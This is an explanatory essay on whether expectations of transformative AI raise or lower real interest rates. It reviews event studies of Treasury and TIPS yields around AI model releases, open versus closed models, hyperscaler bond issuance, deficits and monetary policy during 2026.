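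These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. Chow and colleagues exclude cases in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, because such cases often come from volatile times when their measures are unreliable. A rise of 28 percentage points is 56 times that limit.

The measured slope probably understates how much real rates would rise in a worldwide boom. Forecasters' answers measure investors' beliefs imperfectly, and if half of the variation in the forecasts were noise, a true slope of 1 would be measured as 0.5. Also, a single country that expects faster growth can borrow from abroad, which holds down its interest rate, but the whole world cannot.

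The link between expected growth and real rates could also be weaker than past data suggest. An AI boom might weaken it by bringing more new goods than past growth did, or by leaving bond buyers with a smaller share of the gains. Crises and the adjustment for default risk may also have made the measured slope too high.

A straight line overstates the rise in yields when a boom is only a small possibility, because its slope comes from small changes in forecasts of ordinary growth. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will be 30% a year for the next ten years, and otherwise expect 2%. Average expected growth is then 4.8%, and a slope of 0.53 implies a rise of about 1.5 points in the ten-year yield. But by the earlier formula, a 10% chance of a boom can add at most 1.05 points. For a 30-year bond and a 30-year boom, the slope still implies 1.5 points, while the limit falls to 0.35.

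### The industrial revolution

Real interest rates did not soar during the industrial revolution, but this is not strong evidence against the theory, because growth then was slow by modern standards. Economic historians usually estimate that British output per person grew by about half a per cent a year or less until around 1830.

Under the Ramsey rule, the change in the real rate depends on how many percentage points growth rises by, so two tenfold increases in growth can have very different effects. With an elasticity of 1, going from 0.1% to 1% annual growth raises the real rate by 0.9 points, while going from 3% to 30% raises it by 27 points. The theory therefore predicts the modest real rates of the industrial revolution, even if lenders had foreseen the growth. Those rates show that an economy can be transformed without high real rates if the change takes several generations, and the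 same would be true of AI that spread that slowly.

British lenders in 1780 probably did not foresee the Industrial Revolution, because they had no earlier one to learn from. Even if they had expected it, the effect on real interest rates of less than a percentage point would be hard to find in the records. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and war changed inflation, government borrowing and the risk of default at the same time.

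Data over a longer period fit the theory less well. Schmelzing estimates that real rates have declined steadily for centuries, while growth per person has risen from close to zero to between 1% and 2% a year in rich countries. On its own, that faster growth should have raised real rates by one or two percentage points. Chow and colleagues suggest that governments became safer borrowers and that people may have become more patient. Either change could have outweighed the effect of growth, but no one can measure patience in past centuries well enough to test that explanation.

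## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Growth forecasts reflect everything that affects an economy, so past links between growth and real rates can't show how investors react to AI in particular. Economists have therefore studied how bond yields change when AI news comes out. Most of these studies have found that yields fall, whereas the consumption-smoothing argument implies that long-term yields should rise if a new model makes investors expect transformative AI sooner.

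### Thirty release dates

The most detailed study is by Andrews and Farboodi. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. These four companies most often had models near the top of a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' preferences. Yields may move for reasons unrelated to AI on any one date, but those movements should roughly cancel out over many dates.

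Andrews and Farboodi follow yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, about six weeks each way. They also use a shorter window of 15 trading days on either side. The windows start before the release because some people see a model before the public does. For example, the testing organisation METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

Treasury yields fell around the release of new AI models, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) also fell.

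Many of the windows overlap because 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025. For instance, 26 February 2025 was two trading days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one day before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Andrews and Farboodi's regression treats the change in yields on such a day as the sum of two effects, one typical of the second trading day after a release and one typical of the day before. It separates these effects correctly only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up.

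### Testing whether the fall was chance

Yields moved a great deal between 2022 and 2025, so they could also have fallen around 30 random dates. To find out how often this would happen, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of placebo dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. From these results they computed a p-value, the probability of a change at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no effect. For the 10-year Treasury yield, the p-value is below 0.005 with the 15-day window and 0.04 with the 30-day window.

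This test assumes that companies release models at random times within a year, but one company may rush to release a model because a rival has just released one. A second test therefore keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for any pattern in the releases but assumes that the behaviour of yields did not change over time. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it can use only the 22 dates before 7 July 2025.

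Testing many bonds also raises the chance of a false positive. Andrews and Farboodi tested seven maturities of ordinary Treasury bonds and five of TIPS. If these twelve tests were independent and releases had no effect, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level would be 46%. They corrected for this by comparing the most extreme of the twelve results with the most extreme of the twelve in each placebo set. The table gives the corrected p-values, first for all releases and then for two groups described below.

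| Releases | Placebo dates, 15 days | Placebo dates, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasters expected AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasters expected AI later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only the placebo test with the 15-day window is significant at the 5% level. The correction does not account for the choice between two windows. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for that choice raises the placebo test's p-value to 0.078, so the evidence that yields fall around releases in general is suggestive but not strong.

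### Good and bad news about AI progress

Because a new model can disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. They used forecasts of when a single AI system will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, control robots in general tasks and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved closer to the present around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13.

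Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought good news about AI progress. The fall is significant at the 5% level after correction in three of the four tests, and the placebo test's p-value is 0.014 after doubling to account for the two windows. None of the changes around the 13 disappointing releases was significant.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, especially when the groups are small. A better test of the link is to rank all 30 releases by how much the forecast moved and by how much yields moved, then correlate the two rankings. With the 15-day window, the correlation is 0.50 for 10-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for 10-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. The larger the move towards earlier AI, the more yields tended to fall. With 30-day windows for yields, however, the correlations drop to 0.15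 and 0.22, and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

### Checks for other news

Other news may have caused some of the falls. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model, and investors buy safe bonds in a banking crisis, which lowers yields. When Andrews and Farboodi left out any one date, the results hardly changed. When they left out two or three, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but for some combinations the fall was no longer significant.

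The fall in yields around good-news releases remained significant at longer maturities after controlling for surprises in economic data, expected share-price volatility and the tone of economic news. It also remained significant at long maturities when the placebo dates came from days with other important news, such as US central bank meetings, inflation and employment reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences.

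The main results in the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 releases partly test those results on new data. In the July 2026 version, yields also fell around the nine good-news releases of 2025, though a single year has too few releases for a precise estimate.

Unlike bond yields, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved systematically around good or bad releases, apart from short periods early in the window. This is surprising if the releases changed investors' view of AI enough to move the whole bond market. But share prices vary so much that a change of a few per cent could easily go undetected in a sample of 30 events.

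### Shorter windows

Shorter windows overlap less and contain less unrelated news, but they miss anything investors learned in the weeks before a release. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, counts only the release day. It measures the real interest rate that markets expect for the five years starting five years from now. This rate fell by a total of about one percentage point on 43 release days since January 2023.

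PIMCO does not report testing whether the one-point fall could be chance. If the rate usually moves about 0.06 points a day in random directions, its moves over 43 days would typically add up to about 0.4 points up or down. A one-point fall would then be unlikely but not extraordinary.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, examine four estimates of the long-run real interest rate that exclude the term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up money in long bonds. In three-day windows around AI news, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. A smaller total than the fall in long-term yields is partly to be expected, because PIMCO attributes about half of that fall to term premiums.

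Christensen and Rudebusch warn that their sample is short, that they may have misclassified some events and that the long-run real rate is hard to measure. The three studies also share many release dates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were independent.

### What the standard model implies

In the standard model, real yields can fall for three reasons. Investors may expect less growth, become less certain about growth and save more as a precaution, or see a smaller chance of extinction or of such abundance that nobody needs money.

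Andrews and Farboodi separate the second cause, greater uncertainty about growth, from the other two by using forward rates, which investors can lock in today for loans that start in the future. Only lasting uncertainty would lower these rates more for longer loans. For loans starting in ten years, real forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. The fall hardly varied with the length of the loan, so greater uncertainty seems to have played little part.

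With a risk aversion of 2, a one-percentage-point change in expected consumption growth changes the real rate by two points. If lower expected growth explains the whole fall, each release reduced expected yearly growth by 0.049 points. If a lower chance of an extreme outcome explains it instead, each release reduced the yearly chance by 0.098 points.

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) concluded that releases had led investors to expect less growth, less existential risk or both. In the July 2026 version, they still report the per-release estimates behind this conclusion but call them surprisingly large. Over 30 releases, the estimates add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth, most of the 2% that economists usually expect, or a fall of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. A chance can't fall below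 zero, so investors would have had to start by putting that chance at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least 59% over thirty years.

The totals are also too large because the windows overlap. Thirty windows of 60 daily changes contain 1,800 changes, but the period has only about 820 trading days, so multiplying by 30 counts the average day more than twice. The figure of 0.098 is a simple average over releases, without the regression that separates their effects, so even the figure for a single release may combine the effects of several.

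It is harder to explain why yields fell than how much they moved. Lower expected growth would reduce yields, but it makes little sense for investors to expect less growth because AI is progressing faster than forecasters thought. Less fear of extinction would also reduce yields, and investors might have become less afraid if the new models seemed safer than expected, but Metaculus forecasts of when AI will arrive provide no evidence of that.

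### Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds

Andrews and Farboodi can test whether a smaller chance of an extreme outcome fully explains the change in yields. As in the earlier example, this smaller chance would raise the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day by the same percentage, so the ratio of their prices would not change.

Over the 30-day windows, the ratio of ordinary Treasury bond prices to TIPS prices rose at longer maturities. The rise is significant at the 10% level at maturities of nine years or more, and the evidence is stronger for longer bonds. So a smaller chance of extinction or extreme abundance cannot be the only cause.

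A smaller chance of an extreme outcome could still be one of the causes of the fall in TIPS yields. If investors also came to expect lower inflation, ordinary bonds would gain more than TIPS, even if that smaller chance explained the whole fall in TIPS yields. A greater preference for bonds that are easy to sell would also favour ordinary Treasury bonds. Comparing the two types of bond shows that something else changed, but not how much of the fall in real yields that change explains.

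### Could AI make government debt safer?

Yields could also fall because investors expect more growth. This would happen if most of the gains went to people who do not buy government bonds, or to rich households that save most of what they gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron propose a different reason, that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds more valuable.

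Tax revenue depends heavily on growth, but much public spending does not. When incomes rise, people pay more tax and some move into higher tax brackets. The cost of Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, depends mainly on how many people turn 65, and pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates, using rules of thumb, that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on programmes such as these.

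Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of US government debt. Their estimate accounts for growth also raising real interest rates, which halves the gain. If investors fully took the improvement into account, nominal yields would fall by about 0.7 points (1.01 points in a note to the same article). With half a point of extra growth, debt would reach 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%.

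This explanation requires much smaller changes in beliefs than the standard model does. The 10-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 0.09 percentage points over the fifteen days around each of 17 model releases. If yields fall by 0.7 points for each 0.1-point rise in expected growth, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points per release.

However, the improvement depends on what future politicians do. Congress could use the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. The government might also have to spend much more on people who lose their jobs to AI.

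Andrews and Farboodi tested whether AI news made US government debt safer. If it did, credit default swaps on that debt, which insure against default, should have become cheaper. The price of five-year swaps showed no clear pattern around releases, although five-year Treasury yields fell. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened after good news about AI if government debt became safer and corporate debt did not. Instead, it narrowed slightly, and widened only around the disappointing releases.

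The evidence from default insurance counts against a fall in default risk, but it doesn't rule out the explanation as a whole. A government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation reduce its debt instead of defaulting. Kung and colleagues attribute 0.39 points of the predicted 1.01-point fall to lower expected inflation, 0.44 to a lower term premium and 0.17 to the value investors place on holding an asset that is easy to trade. All three can change without affecting the price of default insurance.

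An improvement in public finances may explain part of the fall in ordinary Treasury yields, but it explains the fall in real yields less convincingly. Lower expected inflation should have little effect on TIPS yields, yet these also fell around good-news releases. They fell most at short maturities, whereas a better budget outlook over the coming decades should matter more for long bonds.

### Open-weight models

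All the flagship models in the main study were closed, meaning users could reach them only through the company that made them or its partners. Other companies, including Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, change and run the models. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that bond yields rise around releases of these open-weight models.

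The study covers 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. The ranges in the table come from several estimates, measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after.

| Change in 30-year yield (points) | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| TIPS | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

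When both kinds of release are combined, the effect is close to zero. If this is right, the new models released from 2022 to 2025 may have had little overall effect on yields, and the fall in the main study depends on which companies it includes. Andrews and Farboodi still found a fall in yields around the good-news releases when they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, but the result was less significant.

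The evidence that bond yields move differently around open and closed releases is stronger than the evidence that they rise around open ones. When Björkegren randomly relabelled the same release dates as open or closed, few of the relabellings produced a gap as large as the real one. But in some tests of the rise around open releases, random dates often produced a similar rise, and for TIPS the rise is not significant at the 5% level.

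Many open and closed releases also came within days of each other. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.3 the next day. Their windows are almost identical, so the regression can identify opposite effects only from days near one kind of release but not the other.

Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to explain why yields move in opposite directions by pointing to investors' expectations of AI capabilities. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many ordinary firms to borrow for their own AI projects, which would push yields up, while large technology companies can pay for much of their investment themselves. Open models might also spread the gains from AI more widely, so more bond buyers expect to become richer. Both explanations are plausible, but the study does not test either.

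Björkegren also divided the releases by how Metaculus forecasts moved and found no meaningful difference in yields. This seems to conflict with the main result of Andrews and Farboodi. But if good news about open models raises yields, it could hide a fall in yields after good news about closed models. The estimates point that way but are far too imprecise to settle the question.

### Why yields did not rise after disappointing releases

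If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. None of the explanations above accounts for this, whether they rely on growth, inequality or government debt.

The average fall in yields is also hard to explain. Investors already expect companies to keep releasing better models, so yields should respond only to surprises, and good and bad surprises should roughly cancel over time. The releases split 17 to 13 between the two kinds of surprise, so the forecasts were fairly balanced. If yields fall after good surprises and don't rise after bad ones, investors could profit by buying long bonds before every release.

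Chance may be part of the explanation. Thirteen releases are too few to rule out a moderate rise, and the results for this group vary from year to year. The study also contains much less independent information than 30 separate releases would provide, because its longer windows overlap. Each lasts 61 trading days, so only about 13 would fit into the whole period without overlapping, and three of the releases came within a single week of November 2025.

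Andrews and Farboodi suggest instead that the disappointing releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and still rose by 0.5 points around the 13 disappointing ones. If so, yields might have fallen a lot around the first group and slightly around the second. But by the autumn of 2023 forecasters already put the probability above 95%, so almost all of this difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. Eleven of the 13 disappointing releases came in 2024 and 2025, and the difference cannot show whether those were good news for investors.

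## Why real yields rose in 2026

US real yields rose by about 0.4 to 1 percentage point in 2026, depending on the maturity. If investors were certain of explosive growth, the rise would have been many times larger. AI has probably contributed, and the clearest evidence is that it did so through technology companies' demand for capital, rather than through households saving less because they expect to be rich.

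### Yields since January 2023

The table compares yields from the month Chow and colleagues published their essay, the start of 2026, and the latest available date.

| US government bond | January 2023 | Early 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year, ordinary | about 3.5% | about 4.3% | 5.07% (early December) |
| 30-year, ordinary | about 3.7% | about 4.85% | 5.43% (15 October) |
| 10-year, inflation-linked | about 1.3% | 1.94% | 2.91% (2 December) |
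| 30-year, inflation-linked | 1.42% | 2.59% | 2.95% (24 September) |

The first two figures for the 30-year inflation-linked bond are official monthly averages from the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, and the latest is from Kotok (2026), *The Scott Bessent Trade*. For the 10-year inflation-linked bond, the early 2026 figure is from a January auction described in TipsWatch's *In a volatile week, auction of new 10-year TIPS* (2026), and the latest is from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

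The nominal 10-year Treasury yield reached 5.34% around 1 October, its highest since 2002, and the 30-year yield reached 5.69%, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

Real yields also rose abroad. In August, Reuters reported that they were at their highest in more than a decade across major economies, including Britain and Germany (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*).

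Higher expected inflation does not directly explain the rise. The gap between ordinary and inflation-linked 10-year yields, a rough measure of investors' expected inflation, fell from about 2.4 percentage points in January to about 2.2 in early December. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, also found that the real yield accounted for most of the rise in the ordinary 10-year yield between late February and late September.

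In 2026 the 10-year real yield rose much more than the 30-year one. If each bond is treated as a single payment, the two yields imply a real rate for the last twenty years of the 30-year bond. That rate was about 2.9% in January and about 3.0% in the autumn, assuming the 10-year real yield in late September was close to the 2.9% reported a week later. So nearly all of the rise in 2026 was in real rates for the next ten years. Between January 2023 and January 2026, by contrast, the rate for the last twenty years roughly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.9%, while the 10-year yield rose by only about 0.6 percentage points.

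### When firms want to invest more

AI can raise the real interest rate by increasing investment demand. If companies expect data centres to be very profitable, they compete for existing savings by offering lenders a higher return. This can happen even if nobody wants to spend future wealth early.

The earlier example with planting shows the difference. There, AI added to next year's other income, so households ate some of the seed. Suppose instead that AI leaves other income alone but makes planting 19% more productive:

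| | Planted | Eaten this year | Eaten next year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 100 | 102 | 3% |
| AI adds to other income | 19 | 106 | 124 | 18% |
| AI makes planting more productive | 27 | 98 | 114 | 18% |

The interest rate is the same in both AI cases, but households in the first save less because they try to consume their future income early. Households in the second save more because the return on planting is high, even though they too will be richer next year.

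Economists need data on household saving and consumption, as well as the interest rate, to tell whether real yields rose because people are spending future wealth early or because companies want to invest more. In the first case, consumption should rise relative to income and investment should not. In the second, companies should invest and borrow more, and others must save more or borrow less.

Comparing yields across maturities also helps distinguish investment demand from consumption smoothing, though less clearly. Investment demand should raise real rates for as long as the building boom lasts, perhaps five or ten years. Consumption smoothing affects yields on bonds that mature after the date when people expect to be rich, which could be any date.

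Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March that companies' demand for capital was probably already raising interest rates. BNN Bloomberg (2026) quoted an estimate of $750 billion to $850 billion a year for the companies' spending. Robertson put bond sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies at almost $220 billion by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025.

The spending matters more for real yields than the borrowing. A company that builds a data centre out of its own profits also uses up savings, because it would otherwise have put the money in the bank, bought bonds or paid it to shareholders, who would have saved some of it.

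### Competition from company bonds

Company borrowing can also raise Treasury yields by drawing money away from Treasuries of the same maturity. Pension funds and insurers buy 30-year bonds because they owe pensions and other payments decades from now, and their money is limited. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* explains that a 30-year bond from a hyperscaler (one of the companies that run the largest data centres), such as Amazon or Alphabet, competes with the 30-year Treasury for this money. Other buyers of the company's bond often protect against rising interest rates by selling Treasuries, which pushes Treasury yields up further.

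*AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test of whether yields rise when Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle borrow. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors Asian economies, looked at 14 of their bond issues between January 2023 and October 2026, leaving out two announcements that came on the same day as major economic data. On announcement days, the 10-year Treasury yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more than on other days, and the real yield by 0.031.

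If none of these moves reversed, they would add up to about 0.4 points, roughly a quarter of the rise in the 10-year real yield since January 2023. The true total could be larger, because investors often know about a big deal in advance, or smaller, because yields may fall back once investors have absorbed the new bonds.

AMRO also separated the yield into the short-term interest rates that investors expect over the life of the bond and the term premium, the extra return for holding a long bond. The term premium rose by 0.025 points, while the change in expected short-term rates was not statistically significant. This fits the explanation that investors need a higher return to absorb a large supply of long bonds. Consumption smoothing would mainly raise expected short-term rates, but with only 14 deals, the test could easily miss a small change in those rates.

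AMRO's result and the studies of model releases together suggest that AI news can push yields up or down. Yields tended to fall when a leading company released a better closed model and to rise when a technology company announced that it would borrow.

There are several reasons to doubt that company debt is the main cause:

- The five companies sold about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first three quarters of 2026, a fifth of what the Treasury raised by selling bonds with maturities of 10 years or more.
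- MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that the companies' bonds compete with Treasuries only if investors see them as close substitutes. As the companies borrow more, they have to pay a larger premium over Treasury yields, so their bonds are becoming less like Treasuries.
- Other companies are selling fewer very long bonds. Without the hyperscalers, according to PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, 30-year bonds make up their smallest share of new company debt in several years.

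The maturities don't fit this explanation well either. The five companies' bonds have an average maturity of 16.5 years, so issuing many of them should raise 30-year yields at least as much as 10-year yields. But in 2026 the 10-year real yield rose more than twice as much as the 30-year real yield.

Even so, BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* finds that demand for long Treasuries has softened a little. The companies are also borrowing more in other currencies, which it interprets as a sign that dollar investors already hold nearly as much of the companies' debt as they want. *Big tech, big debt*, by Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) at the European Central Bank, describes how American technology companies are borrowing more in the euro area. If they compete for savings there as well, AI investment can raise yields in countries that build few data centres.

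### Budget deficits

The economist Robin Brooks thinks government borrowing, rather than AI, explains the rise. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks 2026) uses an accounting identity as evidence. The amounts that American households, companies, banks and the government each save beyond what they invest add up to what the country lends to the rest of the world, or, if the total is negative, what it borrows.

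During the technology boom of the early 2000s, American companies outside finance invested more than they saved, and for a few years they borrowed as much as the whole country borrowed from abroad. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still saving more than they invested. The government was the large borrower, with a deficit for the year that Robertson puts at about 6% of GDP, or $1.9 trillion.

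This shows that the deficit takes far more of the nation's savings than AI does, but a rise in yields has to be explained by a change in borrowing rather than its level. If companies used to save 3% of GDP more than they invested and now save only 1% more, they are still net savers, but they supply 2% of GDP less to everyone else. The federal deficit was already close to 6% of GDP in 2025, so it can explain a rise in 2026 only if investors became more worried about future deficits or less willing to finance the present one. Brooks's data also stop in March, before most of the year's rise in yields.

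Many finance experts agree with Brooks that deficits matter. In a panel reported in Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026), about 80%, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise in long-term yields across advanced economies. Many of them said there were other causes too.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, finds a second piece of evidence in early November, when shares in AI companies fell because investors feared stricter rules and fewer permits for data centres. He argues that if AI had been holding yields up, they should have fallen too. The 2-year and 10-year yields did fall that week, but the "10y10y forward", the rate that current yields imply for a ten-year loan starting in ten years, did not. For example, a 10-year yield of 5% and a 20-year yield of 5.5% imply a 10y10y forward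 of about 6%.

Fear of government debt could plausibly raise rates that far ahead, but an investment boom that might last five years is unlikely to affect them much. The November evidence therefore counts against AI as the reason for high rates in the 2040s, but is much less informative about the 10-year yield. Ordinary bonds do give Brooks some support on distant rates. By the same rough calculation as before, the rate on the last twenty years of an ordinary 30-year bond rose by nearly half a percentage point between early 2026 and mid-October, while the inflation-linked equivalent hardly moved. Investors would want this extra return on ordinary bonds if they feared that the government would let inflation reduce its debts.

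The week was also an imperfect test because other events could have moved yields. The midterm elections could have changed what investors expected of the budget, and Friday's jobs report pushed yields up by showing that employers had added 165,000 jobs, compared with a forecast of 70,000. It is also unclear whether real yields fell. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 7-Year Constant Maturity* records a 7-year real yield of 2.42% on 30 October and 2.46% on 5 November.

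Yields fell instead during an earlier scare about AI. On 15 October the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.10, although two reports had just shown higher inflation than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the fall to doubts about the AI boom. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week. But frightened investors often sell shares and buy Treasuries whatever the cause of their fear, which would lower yields even if AI had played no part in the earlier rise.

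### Inflation and the neutral rate

TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the rise in real yields mostly to the year's inflation shock. At that auction, in August, the yield on the 30-year inflation-linked bond was the highest since 2001. An inflation shock is consistent with the steady inflation expectations, because a central bank that wants to bring inflation down has to raise interest rates by more than expected inflation rises. Because investors trust the bank to succeed, expected inflation stays steady and real rates rise.

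At the start of December, investors were treating a quarter-point rate rise at the Federal Reserve's 9 December meeting as certain, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). Monetary policy could account almost exactly for how much real yields rose at each maturity. If investors expect real short-term rates to be two points above normal for five years and normal after that, the 10-year real yield rises by 1 point and the 30-year by about 0.33. The actual rises in 2026 were 0.97 and about 0.36 points.

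AI could still be part of the reason for tight policy. Central banks try to set interest rates relative to the neutral rate, the real short-term rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows down. If the neutral rate is 1%, a real policy rate of 2% restrains spending. But if AI investment has raised the neutral rate to 2%, the same policy rate no longer restrains spending, and inflation persists.

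BNP Paribas Asset Management notes that investors' forecast of the Federal Reserve's long-run interest rate is at its highest since 2011, and that it began to rise in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The firm considers AI a likely cause. But investors were also learning in early 2023 that the inflation of the previous two years would not disappear quickly, so the timing is weak evidence that AI was the cause.

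Christensen, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, and Rudebusch found that estimates of the long-run real rate fell around AI news, which counts against AI as the cause of the rise in real yields. But they measured movements over three-day windows, which would miss a gradual change, such as investors slowly realising how much companies would spend on data centres. PIMCO adds that the neutral rate could fall if the gains from AI are narrowly shared and this leads people to save more as a precaution.

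### How much growth a one-point rise could represent

Some analysts think investors are starting to expect faster growth. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that bond yields may reflect a coming improvement in productivity from AI investment (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International. Of that fifth, they attribute about 70% to hopes of higher productivity and 25% to company borrowing. They consider inflation and budget deficits more important than AI.

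The 10-year yield rose from about 4.3% early in the year to a peak of 5.34% in October. Applied to that rise, ING's breakdown implies that AI added about 0.2 points, 0.15 through growth expectations and 0.05 through company borrowing. Under the Ramsey rule with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ) of 1, a 0.15-point rise in the yield corresponds to 0.15 points of extra expected growth a year. That is modest even compared with mainstream forecasts. KfW (2026), the German state development bank, cites estimates from the Dallas Fed and Goldman Sachs that AI will add about 0.3 points a year to American growth.

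Now suppose that expected growth explains the whole of a one-point rise in the 10-year real yield. The Ramsey rule gives the extra growth as σ times the rise:

| σ | Extra yearly growth behind a one-point rise | Extra consumption after ten years | Rise in yield if growth of 30% were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 5% | 56 points |
| 1 | 1 point | 11% | 28 points |
| 2 | 2 points | 22% | 14 points |

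The last column assumes that growth would otherwise be 2%. Even with σ at 2, a one-point rise corresponds to growth of 4% instead of 2%, which would be excellent for a rich country but far from explosive. Chow and colleagues' five-year data suggest only about 0.16 points of extra expected growth.

ING's comparison with the dot-com boom supports the same conclusion. The 10-year real yield is about 2.9% now, but it reached about 4% during the boom, when investors hoped the internet would bring a few years of fast growth.

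However, investors may be responding to a small chance that AI brings abundance or extinction, rather than to slightly faster growth. By the earlier formula, a 9% chance of either outcome within ten years would raise the 10-year yield by about 0.95 points and the 30-year yield by about 0.3. This matches the rises of 2026 about as well as tight monetary policy does. The 5-year real yield could help distinguish the two explanations, because the policy example would raise it by two points, while a chance of transformative AI spread evenly over the decade would raise it by only about one. But a mixture of policy, deficits and investment could produce either pattern.

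The companies' own spending doesn't show that they expect explosive growth either. Wachter and Wachter calculate the productivity gain that would justify this spending. A rough version of their calculation can start from an estimate by the research firm Gartner, cited by Yardeni, that operators of AI data centres will need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return. Over five years, that averages $1.7 trillion a year, or about 1.5% of world output. Even if all of this revenue were new output and grew steadily from almost nothing, it would add only about half a percentage point a year to world growth.

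Gartner expects the operators to earn just $3.6 trillion. If lenders come to agree, companies will find it harder to borrow and will build less, and the part of the rise in real yields caused by investment demand should disappear. Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights instead told clients that real yields would keep rising until they stopped the borrowing that had been driving them up.
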